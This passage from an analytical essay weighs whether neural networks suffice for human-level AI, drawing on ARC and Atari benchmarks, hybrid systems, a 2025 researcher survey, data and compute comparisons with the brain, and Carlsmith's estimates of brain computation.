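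The benchmark also suits AXIOM. Its developers designed the games around single-colored objects that move smoothly and interact only occasionally, which matches the model's assumptions. AXIOM saw each frame at full size, while the neural systems received smaller versions. Using more compute for planning, by raising the number of imagined sequences from 64 to 512, made no significant difference. AXIOM learned the details of each game by itself, but its developers had built in the assumption that the world consists of objects with simple motions. Heins and colleagues acknowledge this and say that harder games such as Minecraft would require a way to discover such assumptions automatically.

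AXIOM passes the fourth test with some reservations, partly passes the first two, and has shown little on the third. That is a respectable result for a small team. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, told WIRED the work was "very original," according to a VERSES release carried by Stockwatch.

VERSES then said it was applying AXIOM to the newest ARC contest, according to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary*. On June 18, 2026, the company announced that it would stop all AI research and development. Its chief scientist, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, resigned. VERSES AI (2026) blamed a shortage of capital, the state of its products and the time it would take to earn revenue, so the closure reflects the company's finances more than the method. Research on active inference, the theory behind AXIOM's planning, continues elsewhere. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*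 (2026) argues that active inference suits robots because it treats seeking a goal and reducing uncertainty as a single problem, but the argument is about design, and the paper doesn't demonstrate the approach at scale.

### Program search on the ARC puzzles

Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be "mirror the picture and turn the blue squares red". ARC is a natural test for program synthesis because the rule is a short program and the examples are its specification.

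An almost purely non-neural entry won the first contest, in 2020, by searching through combinations of grid operations that a programmer had written by hand. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Doing much better with the same method was difficult because each extra step multiplies the number of candidate programs. DreamCoder, a system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues from about the same time, dealt with this by turning useful pieces of its solutions into new instructions and training a neural network to guide the search. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt still used search, but a neural network, the language model GPT-4o, proposed every candidate. It wrote thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, and he kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved about half of a public set.

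ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. It reported that the best of 1,455 teams that year scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. In the results of December 4, 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on hidden puzzles, and three other teams also passed 85%. ARC is therefore no longer "largely unsolved", which is how *JaxARC* (2026), a paper on training software for these puzzles, described it that January. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which usually means that a network keeps learning from the puzzle it is trying to solve. All the winning programs run offline, so they don't depend on access to a large company's model over the internet.

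ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. The player receives no rules and no goal and has to discover both by acting. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number that people need. Several groups had a language model write a program that simulates the game, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan ahead. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one such agent, which scored 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol for under $20 a game. *Tycho* (2026) and *Twin* (2026) also describe systems in which an AI builds a program that models an unknown game.

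This is AXIOM's basic strategy of learning a readable model of the game and planning inside it, but AXIOM can build its model only from the kinds of parts its designers gave it, while a language model can write any program it can generate. The hand-built portion is also shrinking. NVIDIA's previous agent used six specialized roles, with 1,821 lines of instructions, and a separate 4,690-line engine to test the simulated game against the record. The newer version replaced all this with a single agent, 50 lines of task-specific instructions and general-purpose tools.

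In early 2025, Chollet and Mike Knoop founded Ndea, a company that aims to build a hybrid system by combining program synthesis with neural networks that guide the search. Chen and a group called Tufa Labs took the top two places in both of the 2026 ARC contests. Ndea's absence from the winners is little evidence against its approach, because Chollet and Knoop also founded ARC Prize, which runs the contests.

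### How hybrids divide the work

When a hybrid system does something impressive, we can learn more about what each half contributed by asking what would happen without it. People tend instead to credit whichever half they already believed in.

Stockfish, the strongest chess program, searches through the legal moves, the replies to those moves and so on, and a neural network scores the position at the end of each line. For example, move A might allow replies that lead to scores of +0.5 and −1.0, while move B allows replies that lead to +0.2 and +0.1. A good opponent will pick the reply that is worst for Stockfish, so A is worth −1.0 and B is worth +0.1, and Stockfish plays B. If it has already examined B, it can reject A as soon as it finds the reply that scores −1.0, without examining any remaining replies to A. Shortcuts like this let it search much further ahead.

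Stockfish already played far better than any person before it added a neural network in 2020. So search and scoring rules that people wrote and tuned were enough for superhuman chess, though the network made the program stronger still. Neither the search nor the network can do anything except play chess, because programmers wrote the rules of the game into the search and the network learned only from chess positions. Stockfish is therefore good evidence that non-neural methods can be extremely strong in a narrow field, but almost no evidence about general ability.

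Many of the AI-written mathematical proofs of 2026 use Lean, a language in which every step of a proof is explicit enough for a computer to check. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, and their sum as 2(m + n). Lean's core, a fairly small program with no learned weights, checks that each line follows from the definitions and the lines before it. If a step is wrong, Lean rejects it, and the language model that wrote it can use the error message to try again. Scott Aaronson reported in November 2026 that Lean had verified the AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and that human experts had worked through the proof and understood it.

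The language model supplies the ideas and the ability to move from one branch of mathematics to another. Lean can fill in some routine steps on its own, but it can't produce a proof of an open problem. The model can write proofs without Lean, but mathematicians then have to check them by hand. OpenAI published GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, for example, as an ordinary mathematical document. (The conjecture says that in any network of points and lines where no single line holds two parts together, some collection of loops uses every line exactly twice.) Lean makes the results trustworthy, which is especially important for long proofs, and the results of its checks can also be used as a reward in training. It doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant to prove, so somebody still has to read that statement.

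NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. The system around a model, often called a harness, controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers. These scores look at first like a counterexample because, on a naive count, the harness contributed 70 of the 100 points.

But much of what a harness does can be very simple. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and compress old material when it ran out of room. With both settings on, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000,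 using a standard harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. With an adapter from the provider, the same model scored 99.9%, according to EconoTimes (2026). A person who lost their notes after every move would also score worse, so these higher scores don't show that the harness is the intelligent part.

A non-neural part can still reduce how much training a system needs. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao built a hybrid that answers questions such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. A network recognizes the objects, and a symbolic program works out the relations between them. She told Scientific American that a pure network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy and that her hybrid needs a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, the hybrid still reaches 92%. For a network of fixed size, a tenth of the examples means roughly a tenth of the training compute.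 If human-level AI allowed a similar saving, R would fall by one order of magnitude, and the forecast date would move a year earlier if effective compute grew tenfold a year. Counting on this would be rash, because relations between colored blocks are unusually easy to write down.

### What AI researchers expected in 2025

The most widely quoted evidence that neural networks won't be enough is an opinion survey. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field and published the results in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

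TechSpot reports that 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. When asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% said at least half, including 24.8% who said three quarters or more. The other 38.2% said a quarter or less.

These figures cover fewer people than the headlines implied. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only about 55% of them, roughly 260 people, took the questions on reasoning. The 61.8% is therefore about 160 people, or a third of the whole sample. People who work on symbolic reasoning were presumably more likely to opt in, since 79% of those who answered called the topic relevant to their own research. AAAI's summary doesn't separate those who answered zero from those who answered a quarter, so it can't confirm Scientific American's report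 that the vast majority said neural networks alone would not suffice.

The meaning of "50% symbolic" is also unclear. A language model with a trillion weights that checks its work in Lean could be almost entirely neural if measured by compute, or half symbolic if measured by number of components. Two people who expected the same system could therefore have given very different answers. "Current AI approaches" is similarly vague, because it may or may not include models that run programs, keep notes and learn from automatic checks.

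The survey shows what its respondents believed at the time, and it is useful evidence that the field as a whole did not share the companies' enthusiasm. Fortune (2025) reported the result alongside a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AGI "could come as early as 2026", and noted that such predictions help to justify enormous spending. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed with the majority and said that scaling up language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. But LeCun has also called neurosymbolic methods incompatible with the way networks learn, so someone can doubt scaling without favoring symbolic methods. The survey also doesn't show whether its respondents are good at predicting AI, and it included no question about what result would change their minds.

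Since the survey, models have gone from 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2, proved open conjectures and begun to work for days on engineering problems. Anyone who read the survey as a prediction that progress was about to stall was wrong. The narrower claim, that scaling alone won't produce AGI, hasn't been tested in isolation, because as companies scaled their models they also changed how they train them and gave them tools, memory and proof checkers.

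The Decoder summarized the weaknesses the panel listed as trouble with long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of past events. Planning has since improved a great deal. Memory mattered as much as the panel thought, at least on ARC-AGI-3, though the remedy there was two settings rather than a new architecture. The lack of continual learning looks like the most lasting of the three weaknesses. Notes let a model look up what happened earlier in a game, but they don't change its weights, so what it learns doesn't become a lasting skill without further training.

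## Judging whether today's neural networks waste computation

Critics often call today's neural networks wildly inefficient compared with the brain. They may mean that a network needs far more text than a child hears, that training it takes too much compute, that it uses too much electricity, or that it stops learning when training ends. These complaints are worth separating because only compute enters the estimate of R directly. A network that needed a hundred thousand times more text than a child could still be the cheapest way to reach human-level AI, since text is cheap and computers process it quickly.

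| | A person | A large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Language learned from | about 1e8 words by age 12 | 1.5e13 to 4e13 tokens |
| Compute for learning | 6e23 FLOP in 20 years, if the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s | 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4; perhaps as much as 2e27 for a very large model now |
| Energy for learning | 3,500 kWh in 20 years | roughly 10 million kWh for a run the size of GPT-4's |
| Learning afterward | continues for life | nothing that lasts without further training |

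### Words, tokens and eyesight

Neural networks appear to use data far less efficiently than people do. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum post from June 2026 that defends them, estimates that a 12-year-old has heard about 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. If a token averages three quarters of a word, those models were trained on about 110,000 and 300,000 times as many words as the child has heard. The post calls the gap "roughly four orders of magnitude", but its own figures give more than five.

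Games and driving show similar gaps. A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in well under a year. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed about 18 years of recorded human games, followed by 13,300 years of play against itself.

Yann LeCun argues that including what children see reverses the comparison. In slides from 2024, he multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibers by 10 bytes per second and by the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in its first four years. This gives 1.15e15 bytes, about 57 times the size of a text collection of 1e13 tokens. The forum post corrects several of his inputs. Measurements suggest that each fiber carries about 10 bits per second, rather than 10 bytes, and the two eyes see much the same thing. With those changes, vision supplies about 2.4e15 bits by age 12. Forty trillion tokens contain about 1.6e14 bits of information, so the child still receives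 about 15 times as much.

Byrnes objected in the comments that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He thinks vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. If so, a child born blind receives less than 2.4e13 bits by age 12, about a seventh of what is in the text. The post's guess is that the other senses together carry about as much data as vision, which would give the blind child much more data than the text contains. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 100, and both are rough. But Byrnes is probably right that eyesight isn't what makes up for the missing words. He adds that a fair comparison would also count the images used to train current models.

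### Compute and energy

Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per weight for each token. Claude Mythos plausibly has 10 trillion weights, according to the post. Training a network that size on 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × 1e13 × 4e13 = 2.4e27 FLOP if it used every weight for every token. Large networks often use only some of their weights at a time, so the true figure could be much lower. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Byrnes cites. Carlsmith thought 1e15 FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain, which comes to 6e23 FLOP over 20 years of life. GPT-4's training therefore used about 30 times as much compute as those 20 years, and the larger run would use almost 4,000 times as much.

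Learning from less data doesn't necessarily save compute. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If each counts as one weight, training a network of that size on a child's 100 million words would take about 1.2e23 FLOP, far less than GPT-4 took. But by the post's estimate, a child's sights, sounds and other sensations, counted as tokens, would match or exceed the text used for a leading model. If that experience counts as training data, at 15 trillion tokens, the same network would need 1.4e28 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude more.

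A person's education also produces only one educated person. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes notes that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much compute as a year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, estimated that training an AI takes several hundred million times as much compute as running one copy for a year. But if a company runs a million copies of a model that took 2.4e27 FLOP to train, each copy's share of the training compute is 2.4e21 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute in a human upbringing. Spreading the training over many copies makes AI cheaper to use, but it doesn't bring forward the first human-level system, because somebody has to pay for the whole training run before there is anything to copy.

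Energy gives another large ratio. The brain's 20 watts add up to about 3,500 kWh over 20 years. An H100, a common AI chip, draws about 700 watts and might manage 4e14 FLOP/s during training, so a run of 2e25 FLOP would use around 10 million kWh. At ten cents per kWh, that would cost about $1 million, much less than the chips. Companies may struggle to connect large data centers to the power grid, which could limit how fast C(t) grows but wouldn't affect R.

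The gap is also narrower when the finished model is running. Eight H200 chips, a typical setup for a leading model, draw about 5,600 watts, as much as 280 brains. But the chips can handle many conversations at once, and with 280 conversations running they would use about 20 watts for each, the same as a brain.

### Learning after training

A model can learn very quickly from whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. According to the post, a leading model can often pick up a new notation from a single example, and can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. Some current models have a window of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which is roughly what a child hears in a month if they hear 100 million words in 12 years. When the window is full, the model has to drop or compress some of the text, and its weights have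 not changed.

Researchers do have ways to change the weights during use. In 2025 Tandon and colleagues published a method that keeps training a model by gradient descent while it works through new text. According to the post, general continual learning would probably also require the model to learn how its surroundings behave, practice on imagined outcomes and revisit old experience, all of which takes compute. The missing ability is a real weakness, but fixing it may well raise the compute requirement, so it can't simply be counted as evidence that networks use too much.

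### Byrnes's case for an undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes thinks that nearly all the compute in today's training is unnecessary. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues from the cortex, which has around 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers. He believes the cortex starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything, from vision to grammar, with the same basic algorithm. A person gets better at controlling an unfamiliar robot within hours, without anyone collecting training data or designing a new brain for the task. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had not been exposed to a grammatical language created one. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

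Byrnes calls the missing algorithm a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks language models lack it and their makers compensate with huge amounts of compute and engineering. He guesses that an AI built on the right algorithm could run a company and would need 1,000 times less training compute than companies were using for language models in 2022. Taking GPT-4 as the reference makes R about 2e22 FLOP. Byrnes expects researchers to train such a system on about ten H100s in a couple of weeks. At their full speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s each, the chips would take 23 days, so his figures are at least consistent with each other.

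The factor of 1,000, though, comes mainly from Byrnes's views about what the brain computes, so it doesn't measure waste in language models. He thinks 1e14 FLOP/s is more than enough to match the brain, and 20 years at that speed comes to 6e22 FLOP, close to his figure for training. If the brain needs 1e15 FLOP/s, the same reasoning gives a factor of only about 30.

A simple algorithm can also require a lot of compute. The code that trains a language model is short, and the post suggests that the code for human-level AI might also fit in a few hundred lines. It suggests that training would still need at least 1,000 times more compute than the best consumer chip can supply. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but getting them to work this well took years of research. The commenter suggested that a brain-like system might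 first match top experts while still about 1,000 times less efficient than a human lifetime of learning. By Byrnes's figures, that would require about 6e25 FLOP, three times as much as training GPT-4.

One of the four objections Byrnes answers is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He concedes that large, sudden breakthroughs are rare, but offers wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that could have come years earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers that carried a $1 million prize and was still unproved when he wrote in June 2025. Few people were trying to improve suitcases, while thousands of researchers are working on AI, so the Riemann hypothesis is the better comparison.

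Another objection is that language models will reach human-level AI before any rival does. Byrnes disagrees, but he doesn't defend his view in the post. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* gives part of his reasoning. It contrasts imitating text with reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and is rewarded for success. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and the only feedback is whether its answer was right. That feedback contains at most one bit of information. Predicting 10,000 tokens of someone else's text, at about four bits each, can supply 40,000 bits. Imitation therefore teaches a model much faster, but Byrnes thinks it is naturally limited to what people already know.

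Different algorithms can need very different amounts of compute to reach the same performance, so Byrnes is right to object when people call a new algorithm "just" another kind of machine learning. This matters even if the new system is still a neural network. In 2020, researchers found that transformers, the design behind today's language models, improved with scale along a different curve from an older kind of network. That is a reason to doubt that today's curves apply to every future design, but it is hardly evidence that a thousandfold reduction in compute is possible.

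The last objection is that language models will discover the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes expects them to help only as search engines and programming libraries do. He adds that he wouldn't much care if he were wrong, because he is mainly worried about what happens after the discovery. The question does matter for forecasts, because an algorithm that needs little compute would probably arrive sooner if AI sped up the search. If R is 2e22, many organizations already have enough hardware, and the date depends on when somebody finds the algorithm.

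### LeCun and Sublime on the architecture

LeCun's objection is narrower, and he wants to keep neural networks. In 2016 he compared learning to a cake, with prediction as the bulk of it, learning from labeled examples as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* notes that this describes the training of modern language models rather well. LeCun objects to what those models predict, and in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* he proposed that a network should learn a simplified model of how the world changes and plan by trying out actions in that model.

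LeCun's argument about eyesight is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's. If children learn from more data than language models do, as LeCun calculates, the brain may not learn especially efficiently, and a machine that learned like a child would have to process an enormous amount of video. LeCun may be right about what networks should predict, but his figures are no reason to expect a smaller R.

In *The AI Race*, the computer scientist Jérémie Sublime (2024) criticizes neural networks more broadly. He argues that a network has fixed inputs and outputs, can learn only from an objective whose slope can be calculated, can't handle symbolic rules, and must be retrained from scratch after any change to its architecture. The paper appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, and the AAAI conference reprinted its abstract in 2025, so the two publications are one critique.

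Most of these objections are less convincing now than when they were made. A model with a fixed format can still do new things by writing programs and operating a computer through text, just as people do new things with a fixed set of senses and limbs. Reinforcement learning requires a differentiable network, but the reward doesn't have to be differentiable. It can raise the probability of whatever the network did before a success, even when the only feedback is that a proof checker accepted the proof. Sublime's own example, AlphaGo Zero, learned from wins and losses, which aren't differentiable either. Engineers can also connect an image-recognition network to an existing language model without retraining the language model from scratch.

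Sublime also argues that repeated training can't lead to an intelligence explosion. He defines a measure of how far a system's abilities extend beyond its training examples, and assumes that for a fixed architecture and problem it falls toward zero as examples are added. But it would also fall to zero for a system that had seen every possible problem and could solve them all. Labs also don't keep the architecture fixed, since they build larger networks as they collect more data. Only his complaint about the sheer volume of data still holds.

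### Attempts to learn from less

Several recent systems learn from much less data than their predecessors. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues) introduced BBF, one of the two neural systems tested against AXIOM. BBF beat the human benchmark on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play, partly because it used larger networks. EfficientZero V2 (2024) adds planning inside a learned model of the game. Its average score on the same test was 2.43 times the human one, but very high scores in a few games account for much of that. It beat the human score in 15 of 26 games, and in Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100, while the human score was about 70,000.

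Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2025, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings. During training, it practiced inside its own simulation without playing the real game. It substantially outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data.

Byrnes thinks imagined practice should be counted along with real practice when we compare how efficiently machines and people learn. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and other board games, played about 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games and imagined the rest, he would still want to know about the 40 million. People can practice in their heads too, but this uses up part of their limited lifetime because they don't take in much else while they do it.

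There are similar tricks for language. Training on the same text four times can work almost as well as training once on four times as much text. In 2025 Yang and colleagues had a model write new documents based on related pairs of documents in its training text, and recovered up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times more unique data, though writing the new documents took extra compute. In 2026 Lee and colleagues saved both data and compute by first training a network on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple rules. The network then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster.

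These gains are useful but far smaller than the 100,000-fold gap in words, and most of them save data by using more compute. Until recently, labs had little reason to look for them because new text was cheaper than getting more out of the text they already had.

### Evolution, size and knowledge

Some of the brain's advantage comes from what it knows before it begins a task. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game, then altered its appearance so that ladders, monsters and other objects were no longer recognizable. The time people needed rose from under two minutes to more than 20. A learning program without such expectations was largely unaffected when the researchers removed the same kinds of cues from a smaller game. So comparing an adult with an untrained network is unfair, although we can't tell from the experiment how much of the players' knowledge came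 from evolution and how much from childhood.

Evolution can't have supplied anything like a library, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes (3 billion base pairs at two bits each), and only part of it concerns the brain. Forty trillion tokens contain about 27,000 times as much information as the whole genome. Evolution could still have provided a good learning rule, helpful assumptions about objects and space, and drives such as curiosity. These may be worth far more than their size suggests. Byrnes expects that a small team of programmers could find the necessary fine-tuning by trial and error. That is optimistic, since nobody knows how much is needed.

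The brain's size probably helps as well, because larger networks need less data to reach the same loss. But it can't explain much of the gap in language. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2022, and a corrected version of their formula from 2024 is roughly

loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. With a trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the last two terms are about 0.03 each. An infinitely large network would have no second term, so it could reach the same loss with fewer tokens, but it would still need about 2.2 trillion. Infinite size would therefore cut the data requirement by a factor of about seven. The formula may not hold for networks unlike the ones Hoffmann's team trained, and the brain is certainly unlike them.

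Size is a better explanation in the case of driving. Tesla's current car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion compressed weights, while the brain has several thousand times as many synapses. Byrnes argues in the comments that no known general learning algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds and videos and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post's writer agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. Byrnes may well be right about today's algorithms, and nobody has tried the experiment at the scale the writer has in mind.

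Language models also learn much more than any person. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 86,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens. Byrnes guessed in 2023 that a language model stores about 100 times as much linguistic information as an adult brain. Some of the extra training therefore goes toward knowledge of obscure languages, old software and minor celebrities, which human-level AI might not need. It is unclear how much compute a lab could save by leaving this knowledge out, because broad knowledge may also help a model reason.

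Byrnes's own figures even suggest that a network can use less computation per thought than a brain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he supposes that the cortex performs 1e14 FLOP/s, that a tenth of it does the kind of work GPT-3 does, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. A thought then uses 1e14 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3e12 FLOP. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 uses 3e11 FLOP, a tenth as much.

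That pass probably takes about 1e12 FLOP, since GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and the forward and backward directions together take six FLOP per weight. The network's advantage over the brain then shrinks to a factor of three, and it disappears if a thought takes more than three tokens. The advantage would be ten times larger if the brain needs 1e15 FLOP/s. The estimate is too rough to show which is more efficient, but it doesn't support the idea that networks waste compute when they run. Any large saving is more likely to be in training.

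### The Riemann hypothesis and the company test

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, a group of famous math problems. Skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that any more of them would be solved by the end of the year (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

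Byrnes had used the hypothesis to argue that a valuable idea can stay hidden for a long time despite a large reward for finding it. That still holds, since this idea took 167 years to find. He also thought that a hard problem might turn out to have an elegant solution, as he hopes intelligence will, but there is no sign of one here so far. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians may find something shorter, and they are still checking a separate 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo drafted without AI.

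The result counts more strongly against Byrnes's view of what language models can do. A model limited to existing human knowledge could not have contributed much to this proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, a kind of help that search engines don't give. The result also makes it more plausible that AI will help discover a better learning algorithm, if one exists. Researchers can test a new algorithm by training a small network with it, so they get some of the quick feedback that mathematicians get.

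The proof falls well short of Byrnes's test of building a billion-dollar company unaided. Alpöge chose the problem and guided Claude's search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. This resembles Byrnes's comparison of current AI to a person who needs angels to step in repeatedly and assign the next task. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies.

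A founder also has no fixed problem like the Riemann hypothesis, and no checker like Lean to reject a bad step immediately. Founders have to decide what to sell, persuade people who may be lying or uninterested, and live for years with decisions whose results come late and depend partly on luck. They also have to remember customers and mistakes, so the problem of continual learning applies too. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

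But the test is too strict for what most people mean by human-level AI. Hardly any individual could pass it, and those who build such companies hire thousands of others. The test is also slow, because companies normally take years to reach $1 billion in revenue. A model capable of this in December 2026 would not yet have had time to prove it. Small businesses that a model runs for months without rescue would provide earlier evidence. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index already provide some, although the client has already decided what needs doing.

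## Estimating how much computation the brain performs

The comparisons so far between brains and networks assume that the brain performs 1e14 or 1e15 FLOP/s. Nobody has measured this figure or could measure it directly, because neurons don't do floating point arithmetic. The higher figure comes from Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy and tried four methods. He counted the signals between brain cells, scaled up the compute needed to imitate parts of the brain, calculated a limit from the brain's energy supply, and looked briefly at how fast the brain moves information.

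Carlsmith tried to estimate an amount of computation that would be enough to do any intellectual task a brain can do, which may be much more than the minimum. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge, and the only bridge you have ever seen is made of steel. You can try to work out how many bricks it would take to replace the steel. If the answer is 100,000, then that many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

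### Counting signals at synapses

A neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends them down a long fiber called an axon. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels along the axon to its synapses. There the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron, by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse.

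Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method. It assumes that a process inside a cell matters to thinking only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can then ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. For the synapses, the calculation is

synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike.

The low estimate is 1e14 × 0.1 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s, and the high one is 1e15 × 1 × 100 = 1e17.

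The number of synapses is the best established of the three factors. The brain has roughly 1e11 neurons (a careful count found 86 billion), and most estimates put the average number of synapses per neuron between 1,000 and 10,000. Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. The total number of synapses could be somewhat above 1e15, but an error of more than a factor of ten seems unlikely.

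The brain doesn't have enough energy for its neurons to average 100 spikes a second, the rate several older estimates used, although some neurons can fire faster than that. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how much energy each spike uses and concluded that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times a second on average. Even when he chose every assumption to minimize the energy per spike, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active neurons. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all. Carlsmith therefore uses 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. If Lennie is badly wrong and the average is 10, the top of the range rises by a factor of ten.

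The least certain factor is the FLOP per spike. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the simplest model needs only one operation, adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. One study found that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. His upper figure of 100 FLOP leaves room for complications. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, allows 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more for learning.

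The estimate also depends on whether idle synapses are counted. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that updates every synapse once a millisecond does 1,000 updates a second per synapse instead of one or fewer, so even at one FLOP per update it needs 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith regards the extra work as an engineering problem, since nothing happens at an idle synapse in the simple model. But ordinary AI chips spend much of their time multiplying by zero, so a machine rated at 1e15 FLOP/s might not be able to skip all the work for idle synapses.

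### Firing, learning and other signals

A model of the brain must also work out when each neuron fires. Neuroscientists have equations for this that differ enormously in cost.

| Model of firing | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich model, updated every millisecond | 13,000 | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, updated every 0.1 milliseconds | 1,200,000 | about 1e17 |

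The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the flow of different ions through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thinks it is more detailed than necessary, and his impression is that many, perhaps most, computational neuroscientists with a view on this would agree. The Izhikevich model reproduces many of the same firing patterns with only two equations.

Firing takes as much computation as the synapses do, even though there are thousands of times more synapses than neurons, because these models recalculate each neuron between 100 and 10,000 times a second, while each synapse receives at most about one spike a second. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, suggested that a program could reduce the computation by collecting a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculating its spikes all at once.

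Nobody knows how the brain learns, so Carlsmith bases his allowance for learning on examples. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the recent activity on either side of it takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. More elaborate models give each synapse several interacting variables, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones, and these might multiply the compute by 2 to 30. Growing new connections is slow enough to ignore. In adult mice, only 3–5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. All of this fits within 100 FLOP per spike, so Carlsmith leaves his range at 1e13 to 1e17. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told him that the brain might also be tuning its ion channels, which would take more compute because there are far more of them than synapses.

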